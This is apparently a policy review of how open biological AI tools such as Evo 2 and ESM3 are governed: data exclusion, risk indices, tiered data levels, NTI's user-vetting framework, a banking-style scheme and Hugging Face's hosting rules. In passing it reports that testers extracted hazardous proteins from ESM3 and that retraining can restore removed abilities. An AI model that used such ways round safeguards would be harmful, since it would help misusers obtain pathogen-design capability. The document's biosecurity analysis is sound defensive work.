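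The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025 and lets anyone download the weights. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. To reduce the risk of misuse, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants). As a result, Evo 2 is poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. This also makes it less useful to public health researchers, since such predictions can help them identify worrying variants early.

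Leaving particular viruses out of Evo 2's training data removed knowledge of those viruses but not the model's general ability to write a small working genome. The data still included viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers later used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for such viruses. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory, although a later analysis found that the model's workable designs stay close to known sequences.

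*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers have obtained known hazardous proteins from ESM3 and that later training can restore some of what Evo 2 lacked, so neither omission is complete or permanent. The review also describes an attempt to make published weights resist retraining, but recommends this method only as a supplement to other safeguards. Leaving out data means that a misuser needs more skill and has to find the missing data. The protection this gives depends on how easy those data are to find.

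### Why a sequence model cannot refuse

Evo 2 cannot write a refusal as a chatbot can, because it produces only DNA letters. A user gives it a stretch of sequence, and it calculates which letters are likely to come next. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests by giving them examples of such requests and rewarding refusals, which works because people describe what they want in words.

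The model also can't infer the user's purpose from a sequence. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker submit the same viral protein, it processes both requests the same way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that the usual methods for making chatbots safe transfer poorly to such models, because those methods depend on the model representing intentions. Developers have to rely on controls around the model, such as choosing the training data, screening the output or restricting access.

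Most of those controls don't carry over to an open-weight model. A developer can screen the sequences that its own server returns, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can skip the screening. If data is removed before training, every copy lacks that knowledge until someone retrains it, which helps explain why the Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale both removed data from the training sets of the models they released.

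A general model that operates a biological AI tool for a user could refuse a request, but anyone who has the tool's weights can run it directly. Refusals are also an unreliable guide to risk when a general model writes the sequences itself. The review cites a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, in which a language model's tendency to refuse was a poor predictor of how risky its protein sequences were.

### How many tools are open

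These three releases are unusually cautious. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It gives a total of 1,107 tools, while *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives 1,131. The tools came from 76 countries.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools in detail. Thirteen of them (23%) received the highest rating, Red, and another 15 received Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open. The 23% applies only to the 57 tools, which the researchers picked for being advanced, though people sometimes quote it as if it described biological AI in general. The researchers did not assess most of the 1,100 or so tools in this detail.

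The ratings combine what a tool can do with how mature and available it is, so some tools may have been rated closer to Red partly because they are easy to obtain. The team also found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility. This is more telling, because the more capable tools should have been harder to get if developers had been holding back their most dangerous work. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed, so outsiders can't check individual ratings. But publishing the list would also help attackers find dangerous tools.

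In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards. They noted that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. They counted access controls as safeguards, so restrictions that a company imposes partly to protect its business can be included.

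A later and larger count, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% have a documented safeguard, almost the same share as in the earlier count, but more than half of the models with safeguards are leading general models. Among models other than the leading general ones, the share is 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models. Developers released the weights of about 23% of all the models, shared the training data for 46% and published code for running 58%. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API.

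These figures come from published papers, and an AI system extracted most of them. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard the system found, but not every paper in which it found none, so the true share with safeguards could be somewhat higher. Drug companies' internal models are largely missing. Epoch AI also didn't assess whether the safeguards work, which would probably have made the results look worse.

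Many of the open tools are narrow, such as programs that predict one property of an enzyme, and don't need to be restricted. The eight open tools with a Red rating are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict access to the other five Red-rated tools. If some of the eight do the same job as a restricted tool, the restriction protects little. The public results don't show how much the tools overlap.

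Developers made about one in five models in the later count by further training an existing model, and 58 of these started from ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3. A decision about releasing one widely used base model can therefore affect dozens of later tools, whose developers may never consider biosecurity.

RAND is building an observatory to keep the index up to date, with summaries for the public and detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator to help developers estimate the risk of their own tools before deciding how to release them. This would at least prompt university groups that now publish everything out of habit to consider the risk first.

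### Biosecurity Data Levels

Governments would have trouble limiting these tools by restricting computing power. Zakaria notes that many of them need only modest computing resources, so restrictions on exports of advanced chips may not affect them. The largest training runs for purely biological models are about a hundred times smaller than those for leading general models, and Epoch AI thinks that progress depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on computing power. Controlling data is therefore more promising.

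In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. A companion paper on pathogen data, by an overlapping group, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

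| Level | What the data could teach a model | Condition for access | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware security keys and hidden watermarks |
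| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how well they spread | Approval of the intended use | The above, plus work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and a record of the data's origin |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secured computer system that holds the data, instead of receiving the data themselves. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and the United States. Nobody has shown that it works for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. Some of the listed technologies are also immature, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that keeping data hidden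 throughout a research project may be impossible.

The secure environment would also prevent users from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Such a model would have to stay on a controlled computer, much like the larger versions of ESM3. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could then release other models more freely, because people who downloaded them would lack the data needed to add dangerous abilities.

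The levels set how strict access should be, but not which applicants should get it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the proposal as a complement to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for vetting prospective users of the tools themselves.

### What the levels could protect when so much is public

The obvious objection is that much of the data is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall high-risk data from the open web. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would apply the rules only to newly created data. This is a large concession, because AI models have used collections of viral sequences for years. In Epoch AI's later count, 38 of the models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

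The case for going ahead rests on the difference between genome sequences and functional data. A genome sequence lists a virus's genetic letters but doesn't show how well the virus spreads or evades immunity. To find that out, scientists have to run experiments that link changes in the sequence to changes in behaviour. The resulting functional data are scarce because the experiments take money, skill and a suitable laboratory. Chai Discovery could rebuild AlphaFold 3 in months because it had a published method and public structures to work from. It couldn't have rebuilt a model that depended on measurements nobody had made or released. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect that biological models will still need large datasets, because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to do without them.

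The argument for this is stronger than the evidence. The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 show that removing viral sequences weakens a model, but sequences mostly belong to BDL-1, where much of the material is already public. The higher levels depend on the assumption that functional data add dangerous abilities that sequences alone can't provide. Bloomfield and colleagues say that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the framework if models can generalise well enough from such data. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without functional data could help settle this, though the more dangerous model would need protection.

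The objection that the data is already public is therefore very strong against restricting old sequences and much weaker against protecting new experimental results. But protecting new results would help only gradually, as models come to depend on data that doesn't exist yet.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how this would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun to respond, and studies of how it enters human cells followed within weeks. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of those studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and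 a panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions on them before anyone knew how serious the virus was.

Even a short delay could have done a lot of harm. A rule that lifts the restrictions automatically when a new virus starts to spread among people, and lets a panel restore them later, would avoid most of the wait. It would also release the data when they might be most useful to an attacker, but in a fast-moving epidemic it is probably better to take that risk than to wait.

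Managed access would also hinder ordinary research. Guerra at RAND cited human genome data as a precedent for it, but committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to consider a request for such data, and scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to an independent body. Under their proposal, Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board to write specific rules, naming the virus families, kinds of data and quantities that each level covers. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which many existing US research rules do not cover. The board would be separate from the NIH because the NIH pays for much of the research it would otherwise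 have to judge.

The US government's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. This is compatible with restricting some data if the restricted band stays as narrow as its proposers intend, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect common standards to improve the data available to legitimate developers. But a US board could not stop a laboratory abroad from publishing comparable measurements, and one such publication would undo the restriction everywhere. Data controls share this weakness with controls on tools, though far fewer laboratories can run these experiments than can retrain a published model.

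## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for vetting users

Rules on new data would mostly affect future models, but developers who already have a capable tool must decide who may use it. They had little guidance until January 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework divides tools into four levels of risk and sets out what a user should have to show at each level. More than 30 experts contributed through interviews, comments and a workshop. The framework is voluntary, and Carter and Butchello expect developers to adapt the details.

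### Four levels of risk

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
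| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

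To place a tool in the table, a developer first asks how much it could help someone do harm. Carter and Butchello provide a list of misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from the Global Risk Index. They then name three factors that can raise the level:

- **New experimental data.** A model that learns from measurements nobody else has may gain abilities that other models lack. The concern grows if the developers run experiments on a large scale or in repeated rounds to improve the model.
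- **Novel designs.** A tool may deserve a higher level if it can produce working molecules very unlike those in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work.
- **Generality.** A model that works across many organisms gives a misuser more options than one that works on a single virus.

The framework doesn't combine these factors into a score. The level 2 example is extremely general, but apparently it isn't rated higher because nobody has validated it in a laboratory. Developers would grade their own tools, and two careful developers could grade the same tool differently. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established method exists for assigning the levels. They would like developers to work with biosecurity experts, but many developers don't know any.

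Access to AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, discussed in the previous section, doesn't match these examples. AlphaFold 3 resembles the level 1 example, which anyone may download, yet Google DeepMind requires academics to apply for the weights and refuses to give them to companies. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example and might belong higher, because researchers have since shown in the laboratory that some genomes designed with the Evo models work. At level 2, its weights should go only to identifiable users, but anyone can download them. NTI graded neither model, so these comparisons are only an interpretation of its examples. They suggest that existing restrictions follow commercial interest at least as closely as risk.

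### Downloads and API accounts

Throughout the grid, API access lowers the requirements by one level. Using a level 4 tool through an API, for example, requires the same checks as downloading a level 3 tool. The host of an API can count a user's queries, notice odd patterns, screen what the user submits and ask heavy users for more evidence.

Carter and Butchello also say that many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped. The lower requirement therefore relies partly on oversight that hosts still have to build. A developer who put a level 2 tool behind an API and never looked at the logs would be admitting anonymous users with very little monitoring to compensate.

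A developer can also release only some parts of a model. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. If the training data are also public, others who can afford the computing can rebuild the model, much as competitors did with AlphaFold 3.

The framework relies on licences to control what people do with their copies. A level 1 tool can have an ordinary open-source licence. At level 2, users may pass the model on only to other identifiable, legitimate users, which in effect makes each recipient responsible for vetting the next. At levels 3 and 4, they may not pass it on at all. Developers could ask users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or keep the weights in a protected computing environment that prevents users from exporting them. A signature mainly restrains people who worry about breaking a contract, while the protected environment would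 also restrain people who don't.

### What an applicant has to show

The checks build on one another, so an applicant for a riskier tool must pass the earlier ones as well.

- **Identifiable, legitimate users** pass an automated check of their email address or phone number and show a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can establish the link. If the developer has never heard of the institution, it looks for a website or other public information.
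- **Users with a reason to use the tool** also speak to the developer by phone or video, or show government identification. The developer looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. They complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
- **Users with a specific project** also provide evidence of it, such as a grant or proof that their institution supports or oversees the work. The developer can contact a second person at the institution who knows the plans.

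Carter and Butchello took these checks largely from companies that sell synthetic DNA. Those companies apply stricter checks when a customer orders a risky sequence, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature. The framework is less strict because an AI tool supplies only information, while a DNA company ships physical material.

Users in the middle group are supposed to have a reason to use the tool, but the suggested checks only cover who they are. Nobody has to examine the reason until a user wants to download a level 4 tool, so in practice it could be one sentence on a form. The framework does say that good reasons should, wherever possible, include peer review, reproducing a result and improving the model.

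### The gene-therapy tool, applicant by applicant

Suppose a developer has built the level 3 tool in the table. It proposes variants of a gene-therapy virus that a patient's existing immunity would be less likely to block. That ability would be more worrying in a tool for dangerous viruses, but this model was trained on data from one kind of virus and probably wouldn't work on others. Three applicants want to use it.

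| Applicant | For an API account | For a download, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| University group | A university email address | A video call or identity document, publications or conference talks, a reason, and agreement not to share the model |
| Start-up | A company email address, plus a website or other public information if the developer doesn't know the company | The same identity check, evidence that the company works in a relevant field, a reason, and agreement not to share the model |
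| Unaffiliated researcher | Membership of a relevant group, or an explanation that the developer accepts | The same identity check, publications or conference talks, or another explanation, a reason, and agreement not to share the model |

The university group could get an API account within minutes. It might still want to download the model, because researchers often improve a model by training it further on their own results. Some APIs allow this without revealing the weights, in which case the group may not need a copy.

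The start-up has more reason to want a download, since using an API would reveal its unpublished designs to the host. It's also harder to check, because a company founded last month may have only a one-page website and no publications, and an impostor could produce the same. Vetting then depends mostly on the video call or identity document, which shows only that a real person is applying.

Whether an unaffiliated researcher gets access depends almost entirely on the developer's judgment. A retired virologist with a hundred publications would easily pass the scientific check for a download, but she could fail the simpler affiliation check that comes before it. Although the framework doesn't exclude her, it doesn't guarantee that she will get an answer.

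If the developer later expanded the tool to many viruses and validated it with new experiments, the tool might move to level 4. The university group would then need to document its project before it could download the new version. The start-up could show its investors' funding and its internal oversight, if it had any. The retired virologist would have no institution to support her project or colleague there to confirm it, so she would probably have to use the API.

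### A scheme modelled on banking rules

*Know Your Scientist*, a February 2026 paper by Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton of Georgia Tech and Yale Law School, proposes giving much of the vetting to the researchers' employers. It adapts banks' anti-money-laundering checks into a three-tier scheme.

In Tier I, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity, role and purpose. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and sets stricter requirements for them when a tool is riskier. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research under existing oversight, or a good record of compliance. Both the host and the institution exclude anyone on the Entity List or on government lists of sanctioned parties and terrorist organisations, and anyone convicted of a biological weapons offence. An independent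 researcher needs a sponsoring institution, whose standing suffers if the researcher misuses the tool.

In Tier II, the host screens outputs with software that compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. Feldman, Feldman and Anton don't trust such software to decide what is dangerous, so a match only prompts a person to look at the user's declared purpose. A vaccine researcher can be expected to produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, but a user who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes (the small genomes inside a cell's energy-producing structures) would need to explain them.

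In **Tier III**, the host monitors each user's behaviour over time. Many small signals can together trigger a review even if no single request would. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend the account.

The US government already divides responsibility this way for dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, federal law determines which agents need control and who may not have access, while registered institutions control access day to day. Unlike that programme, which has the force of law, the new scheme would begin with hosts' terms of service. Its main penalty would be loss of access, which would apply to a whole institution if it repeatedly vouched for the wrong people.

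Hosts would also share a list of the users and institutions they had expelled. If most hosts joined, this would be a good way to stop expelled users from moving to another host. But a researcher wrongly expelled by one host could lose access everywhere, and Feldman, Feldman and Anton leave appeals to the individual hosts. The risk of a whole university being expelled could also make its administrators reluctant to vouch for anyone unusual.

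Both proposals make the checks stricter as the risk rises, favor tools that stay on a host's computers, and treat a scientist's institution as important evidence of legitimacy. But Carter and Butchello would let a vetted user download even a level 4 model, whereas Feldman, Feldman and Anton say their scheme can work only if tools are not open source. NTI's framework also leaves the developer or platform to judge applicants, while in the banking scheme the institution judges the researcher and the host judges the institution. A host would therefore have to assess perhaps a few thousand institutions instead of every scientist in them.

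### Intent, insiders and borrowed accounts

Verifying who someone is reveals little about what they intend. Marshall and colleagues, who built the BioTIER test, list this among the unsolved difficulties of giving verified researchers more access, along with shared credentials, impersonation and uneven oversight. To address it, NTI's framework requires project documents at the highest level. The banking scheme compares users' behaviour with their stated plans, which is probably the better test because writing a false project description is easier than faking months of consistent behaviour. But a user who declares a broad purpose, such as vaccine research, can easily explain many suspicious outputs.

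Insiders are even harder to screen out, because a scientist with a real post and a funded project passes every check in both proposals. Feldman, Feldman and Anton concede that slow, careful misuse would be difficult to detect, that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people, and that no access system fully solves the problem. Their scheme would still create a record that investigators could trace to a person and an employer, which may deter people who fear getting caught.

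Most of that record is lost once a user downloads the tool. At level 4, NTI's framework would let some of the people best able to exploit a dangerous tool download it after a single round of checks and use it unobserved. Carter and Butchello suggest a protected computing environment as an option, but requiring one for those tools would be more sensible.

APIs are particularly vulnerable to borrowed accounts. An email check shows only that someone controls an address, yet it may be the main evidence of identity for API access to a level 3 tool. A video call makes impersonation harder at the start, but an approved user can still lend out a password later. The host may notice if the account suddenly behaves differently. If the tool is downloaded, a user has no account to lend but can copy the file for someone else, and usually only the licence forbids this.

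### Scientists at poorer or unfamiliar institutions

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria. People they interviewed also wanted human review of applications, and free or cheap access for everyone who qualifies.

Their best reply is that a model hosted behind a simple API could reach more scientists than an open release, even after some fail the checks. Open weights are of little use to a laboratory that lacks the computers to run a large model or the specialists to set it up. Hosting works only if someone pays for the computing, and only for scientists who don't need to change the model extensively.

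Flexible criteria also have a drawback. An honest scientist at an unknown institute may have only a "reasonable explanation" to offer, and an impostor can offer one too. If the developer accepts such explanations freely, the check becomes weak, but rejecting them excludes the people the flexibility was meant to help.

The banking scheme would probably be harder on these scientists. Several of its suggested signs of trust, such as federally funded research, suit US universities best. Feldman, Feldman and Anton argue that people without an institution have little need for the most powerful tools, because designs have to be tested in a laboratory to have any practical effect. That argument is persuasive for someone who wants to design an organism, but less so for a computational biologist who improves models and does no laboratory work.

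Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One person interviewed for NTI's framework said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. International users could also be reluctant to join a platform run by the US government.

### What six organisations had done

Carter and Butchello studied six organisations, which they don't name. Three had working arrangements:

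- A small foundation gives approved partners access to biological datasets, mainly so that the scientists who produced the data have time to publish first.
- A US national laboratory has published some of its biodefence tools and plans to share others with vetted collaborators. Outsiders can use its most sensitive systems only on site and under supervision.
- A group at a US national laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. It runs the model for federal agencies and briefs them on the results, so the agencies never handle the model themselves.

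The other three were still making plans. They were a small international organisation with tools for testing DNA screening, an international vaccine collaboration, and a funder that develops biological models and runs a platform for them.

The small organisations worried about legal fees, hosting costs and staff time. The national laboratories already had lawyers, computers and procedures for checking collaborators, and reported no such problems. Many interviewees had judged the risks of their tools case by case with little guidance, and several wanted standard licences to avoid paying for new ones.

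These cases are weak evidence for the framework. The foundation mostly deals with people it already knows, and the two national laboratory projects serve chosen collaborators or government agencies. None of the three working arrangements screens large numbers of strangers, which the developer of a popular tool would have to do. The cases don't show how often an impostor would pass or how many honest applicants would give up.

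### Journals, careers and the cost of vetting

Rivera (2025) made the strongest case against the framework four months before it came out, arguing in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that managed access was not the right control for current tools. Rivera worked at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research network, and also contributed to NTI's project.

His main objection is the burden on academic groups, which would have to pay for servers, build an API and maintain it for years, probably without extra money or staff. They would also have to decide which strangers to trust, which biologists aren't trained to do. For example, if 2,000 people a year asked to download a level 3 tool and each check took half an hour, a group would spend 1,000 hours a year on checks, more than half of a full-time job. Carter and Butchello themselves say that groups with few resources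 or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even the simple registration they suggest for level 2.

Rivera also objects that restrictions hinder peer review. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, scientists complained in an open letter that even the reviewers had not been allowed to see it. The public server accepted only ten submissions a day and a fixed set of small molecules, so outsiders couldn't test the developers' claims properly.

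Under NTI's framework, reviewers would count as people with a legitimate reason to see the full model, and a developer could set different conditions for the code, data and weights. Journals would still have to accept this arrangement, and most require open data and tools. The group with the epidemic model found very few journals that would publish its results. *Science* made an exception for a Microsoft study of weaknesses in DNA screening. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation offer the study's sensitive data and tools under tiered access.

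Career incentives may be a more persistent obstacle. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees describes how long it took those committees to give credit for open-source software. He expects that most would not give similar credit for a managed release. A young scientist who followed NTI's advice could therefore do extra work and receive less credit.

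Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Rivera proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host the tools found to need restriction. Either proposal would relieve academics of hosting costs, but someone would still have to vet users. The banking scheme moves that work to universities, which already check their staff, but the work would still cost money.

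Sharing one approval across tools could reduce the cost of vetting. The US research programme All of Us, which holds genetic and medical data, uses what Rivera calls a passport. An institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for its users. Each user takes training, passes an exam and agrees to a code of conduct. After that, users describe each new project but don't have to apply for access again. Rivera recommends this model for sensitive data, but it would suit tools just as well. If the 2,000 applicants in the example each wanted five tools, a common passport would replace 10,000 identity checks with 2,000. However, a stolen or wrongly issued passport would be more valuable, because it would give access to more tools.

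Rivera's remaining objection is that nobody has defined the threats clearly enough to justify these burdens. The Global Risk Index, published the same month, partly answers him by identifying a small group of tools with a high potential for misuse, though outsiders can't check its ratings. His argument is a good one against vetting the users of a thousand ordinary tools, but NTI doesn't propose that, and the argument is much weaker when only a dozen tools are involved.

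### Adoption since January 2026

At the launch, NTI said it would explore building a platform to demonstrate the framework. A month later Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to its biology programme, described firmer plans to define the risk levels clearly and develop the platform with partners.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has come closest to adopting the approach. It is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, meant to support vaccine work from the first detection of a pathogen to the application for approval. Carter and Olsen say in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter verification for riskier data and tools. The same system will protect patient data and trade secrets, so CEPI would need much of it even without concerns about weapons, which makes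 the cost easier to justify.

CEPI did not come to the framework independently. Carter advises it on biosecurity, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supports both CEPI's biosecurity work and NTI's framework. Technical development of the platform has just begun. CEPI wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, while participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted decisions about trusted institutions to take account of local circumstances. CEPI will have to reconcile the two before it can admit users from around the world.

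AI developers run their own vetting programmes, with no common system connecting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users before giving them access to some advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind also limits AlphaProteo, a biological AI tool, to selected researchers. In July, Marshall and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically deployed verification by institution for AI biosecurity, and in September *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still listed the lack of a binding verification regime for model access as a gap.

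The software for controlling access is further along than the institutions needed to verify users. *BioFirewall* (2026) provides research code that screens a design, weighs the result against the user's access tier, and withholds the designs it rates most dangerous from users in every tier. The code can connect to an outside service that checks whether a user is legitimate, but somebody still has to provide that service.

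## Hugging Face and other platforms that host biological tools

NTI's framework lets either a developer or a platform vet a tool's users. For a university group with a single tool, vetting by a platform is usually more realistic, because the platform can spread the cost of the checks over many tools. Unlike a developer, a platform can also withdraw a tool whose developer has moved on to other work or refuses to act, block a user from everything it hosts, and notice when one person uses several developers' tools in turn.

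How much a host can see depends on its service. Hugging Face stores models and datasets for download, and GitHub mainly stores code. Tamarind Bio, Neurosnap and Galaxy run biological tools and send back the results. Cloud providers rent out computers on which customers run whatever they like. Some companies do several of these things. Hugging Face, for example, also runs models for customers.

| Service | What the host normally sees | What it can do about misuse |
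|---|---|---|
| File downloads | The account, the file and any form the user filled in | Restrict or remove the file, close the account |
| Running tools for users | The account and every input and output | Screen, limit or refuse requests, close the account |
| Renting out computers | Billing details and the amount of computing used | Suspend the customer |

### Gating on Hugging Face

NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, says the platform has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. That is too many models to review by hand, and Hugging Face leaves most decisions about access to the people who upload the models.

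Gating, which is off by default, gives uploaders some control over who can download a model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the site normally approves requests for a gated model automatically, so anyone who shares their personal details gets the files. The uploader can instead choose to review each request manually. Datasets can be gated too. Owners can add questions to the access request form, require users to accept their terms, and download a list of everyone who requested access, according to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*.

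Automatic approval does not meet even the lightest check in NTI's framework, because nobody confirms that the user has a link to a relevant institution. It leaves a record that investigators could use later, but a user can give a false name. Manual approval can be as strict as the uploader likes. For example, the developer of the gene-therapy tool in the previous section could speak to every applicant by video before approving a request. Hugging Face would supply the form and the queue, but the developer would still do the checking. Gating therefore saves a small group from building its own access system but saves very little staff time.

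Gating can also frustrate applicants. A Stanford laboratory asks people who want to use its medical models about their ethics training. In *Gated Models*, a post on Hugging Face's user forum, it complained that it could reject applicants on the website but not tell them why, even though some had only made mistakes on the form. Hugging Face also grants access only to individuals, not to whole organisations. This makes a download easier to trace, but a laboratory with twenty members has to send twenty requests.

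### How Hugging Face removes a model

To open a Hugging Face account, a person must be at least 13 and give an email address, a username and a full name. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require this information to be accurate but describe no identity check. The terms also let the company remove any content it has a concern about, at its sole discretion, and close any account with or without cause. These powers are broad enough to cover a dangerous biological model.

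Hugging Face's controls don't extend to copies people have already made. Anyone who makes a repository (a project's collection of files) public grants every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and redistribute its contents, although any licence attached to the files still applies. If the owner later closes the account, Hugging Face tries to delete the files within 90 days but doesn't delete other users' copies.

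Any user can report a repository on Hugging Face. According to the site's *Moderation*, the user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. This works well enough for disputes about copyright or bias but poorly for biological hazards, because a specialist who publicly explains why a model is dangerous also tells people who would misuse it which model to download before it is removed. A private channel for these reports, with a biosecurity specialist to read them, would be a cheap improvement.

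ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the company's rules, shows that the owner of removed content can complain by email or go to a certified dispute settlement body. Before removing content, Hugging Face can make it less prominent or ask the owner to change it. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also lists gating a high-risk model or making it private. Gating would often suit a biological tool better than removal, since most of its users have good reasons to want it.

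### Rules on biological risk, and Nvidia's purchase

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have a rule specific to biological risk. Its content policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, and requires users to reduce the risk that an upload could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' summary mentions no similar duty for models that could help design a pathogen. Hugging Face's 2023 post *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasised consent, which is a sensible basis for rules on fake images of real people but has little to do with a model of viral proteins.

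The policy lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, as ConductAtlas notes, so the company could act against a biological model without changing its rules. But developers can't tell in advance what would lead it to act. The company scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These scans detect software that could harm a computer, but they can't show what a model has learned about biological viruses.

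The gap may exist partly because Hugging Face didn't think the danger was great. In its comments to the US standards agency, *2024 NIST GENAI Response* (2024), it judged attacks using the AI of that time unlikely because attackers would still need materials and laboratory skill. The 2025 laboratory trial somewhat supports that view for novices, but trained scientists are more likely to use the biological models that Hugging Face hosts.

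Biohub, a US non-profit that offers biological models and data, has an *Acceptable Use Policy* that explicitly forbids using its services to research biological or chemical weapons or to reconstruct sequences of concern. Biohub can enforce this rule on tools it runs itself, but it would rarely learn if someone broke the rule using a downloaded file.

GitHub designed its rules for dual-use code around computer attacks. When attackers are using a project to spread malware, GitHub usually puts the project behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. It keeps such restrictions temporary where it can, and it doesn't aim to remove dual-use material permanently. GitHub also bans content that furthers terrorism. That ban would cover a group that announced a terrorist purpose, but it would hardly cover a scientific tool that someone uploaded without comment.

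Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but Hugging Face's rules haven't changed so far. Its content policy is still dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

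In its announcement, Nvidia promises an open platform where developers choose their models. The company mentions improving safety and model evaluation, but not biology. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so after the sale the biggest publisher there would also have the final say on removals. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, NDTV reports. This central position would also make Hugging Face a very good place for a biosecurity rule, since few other hosts could reach so many developers at once.

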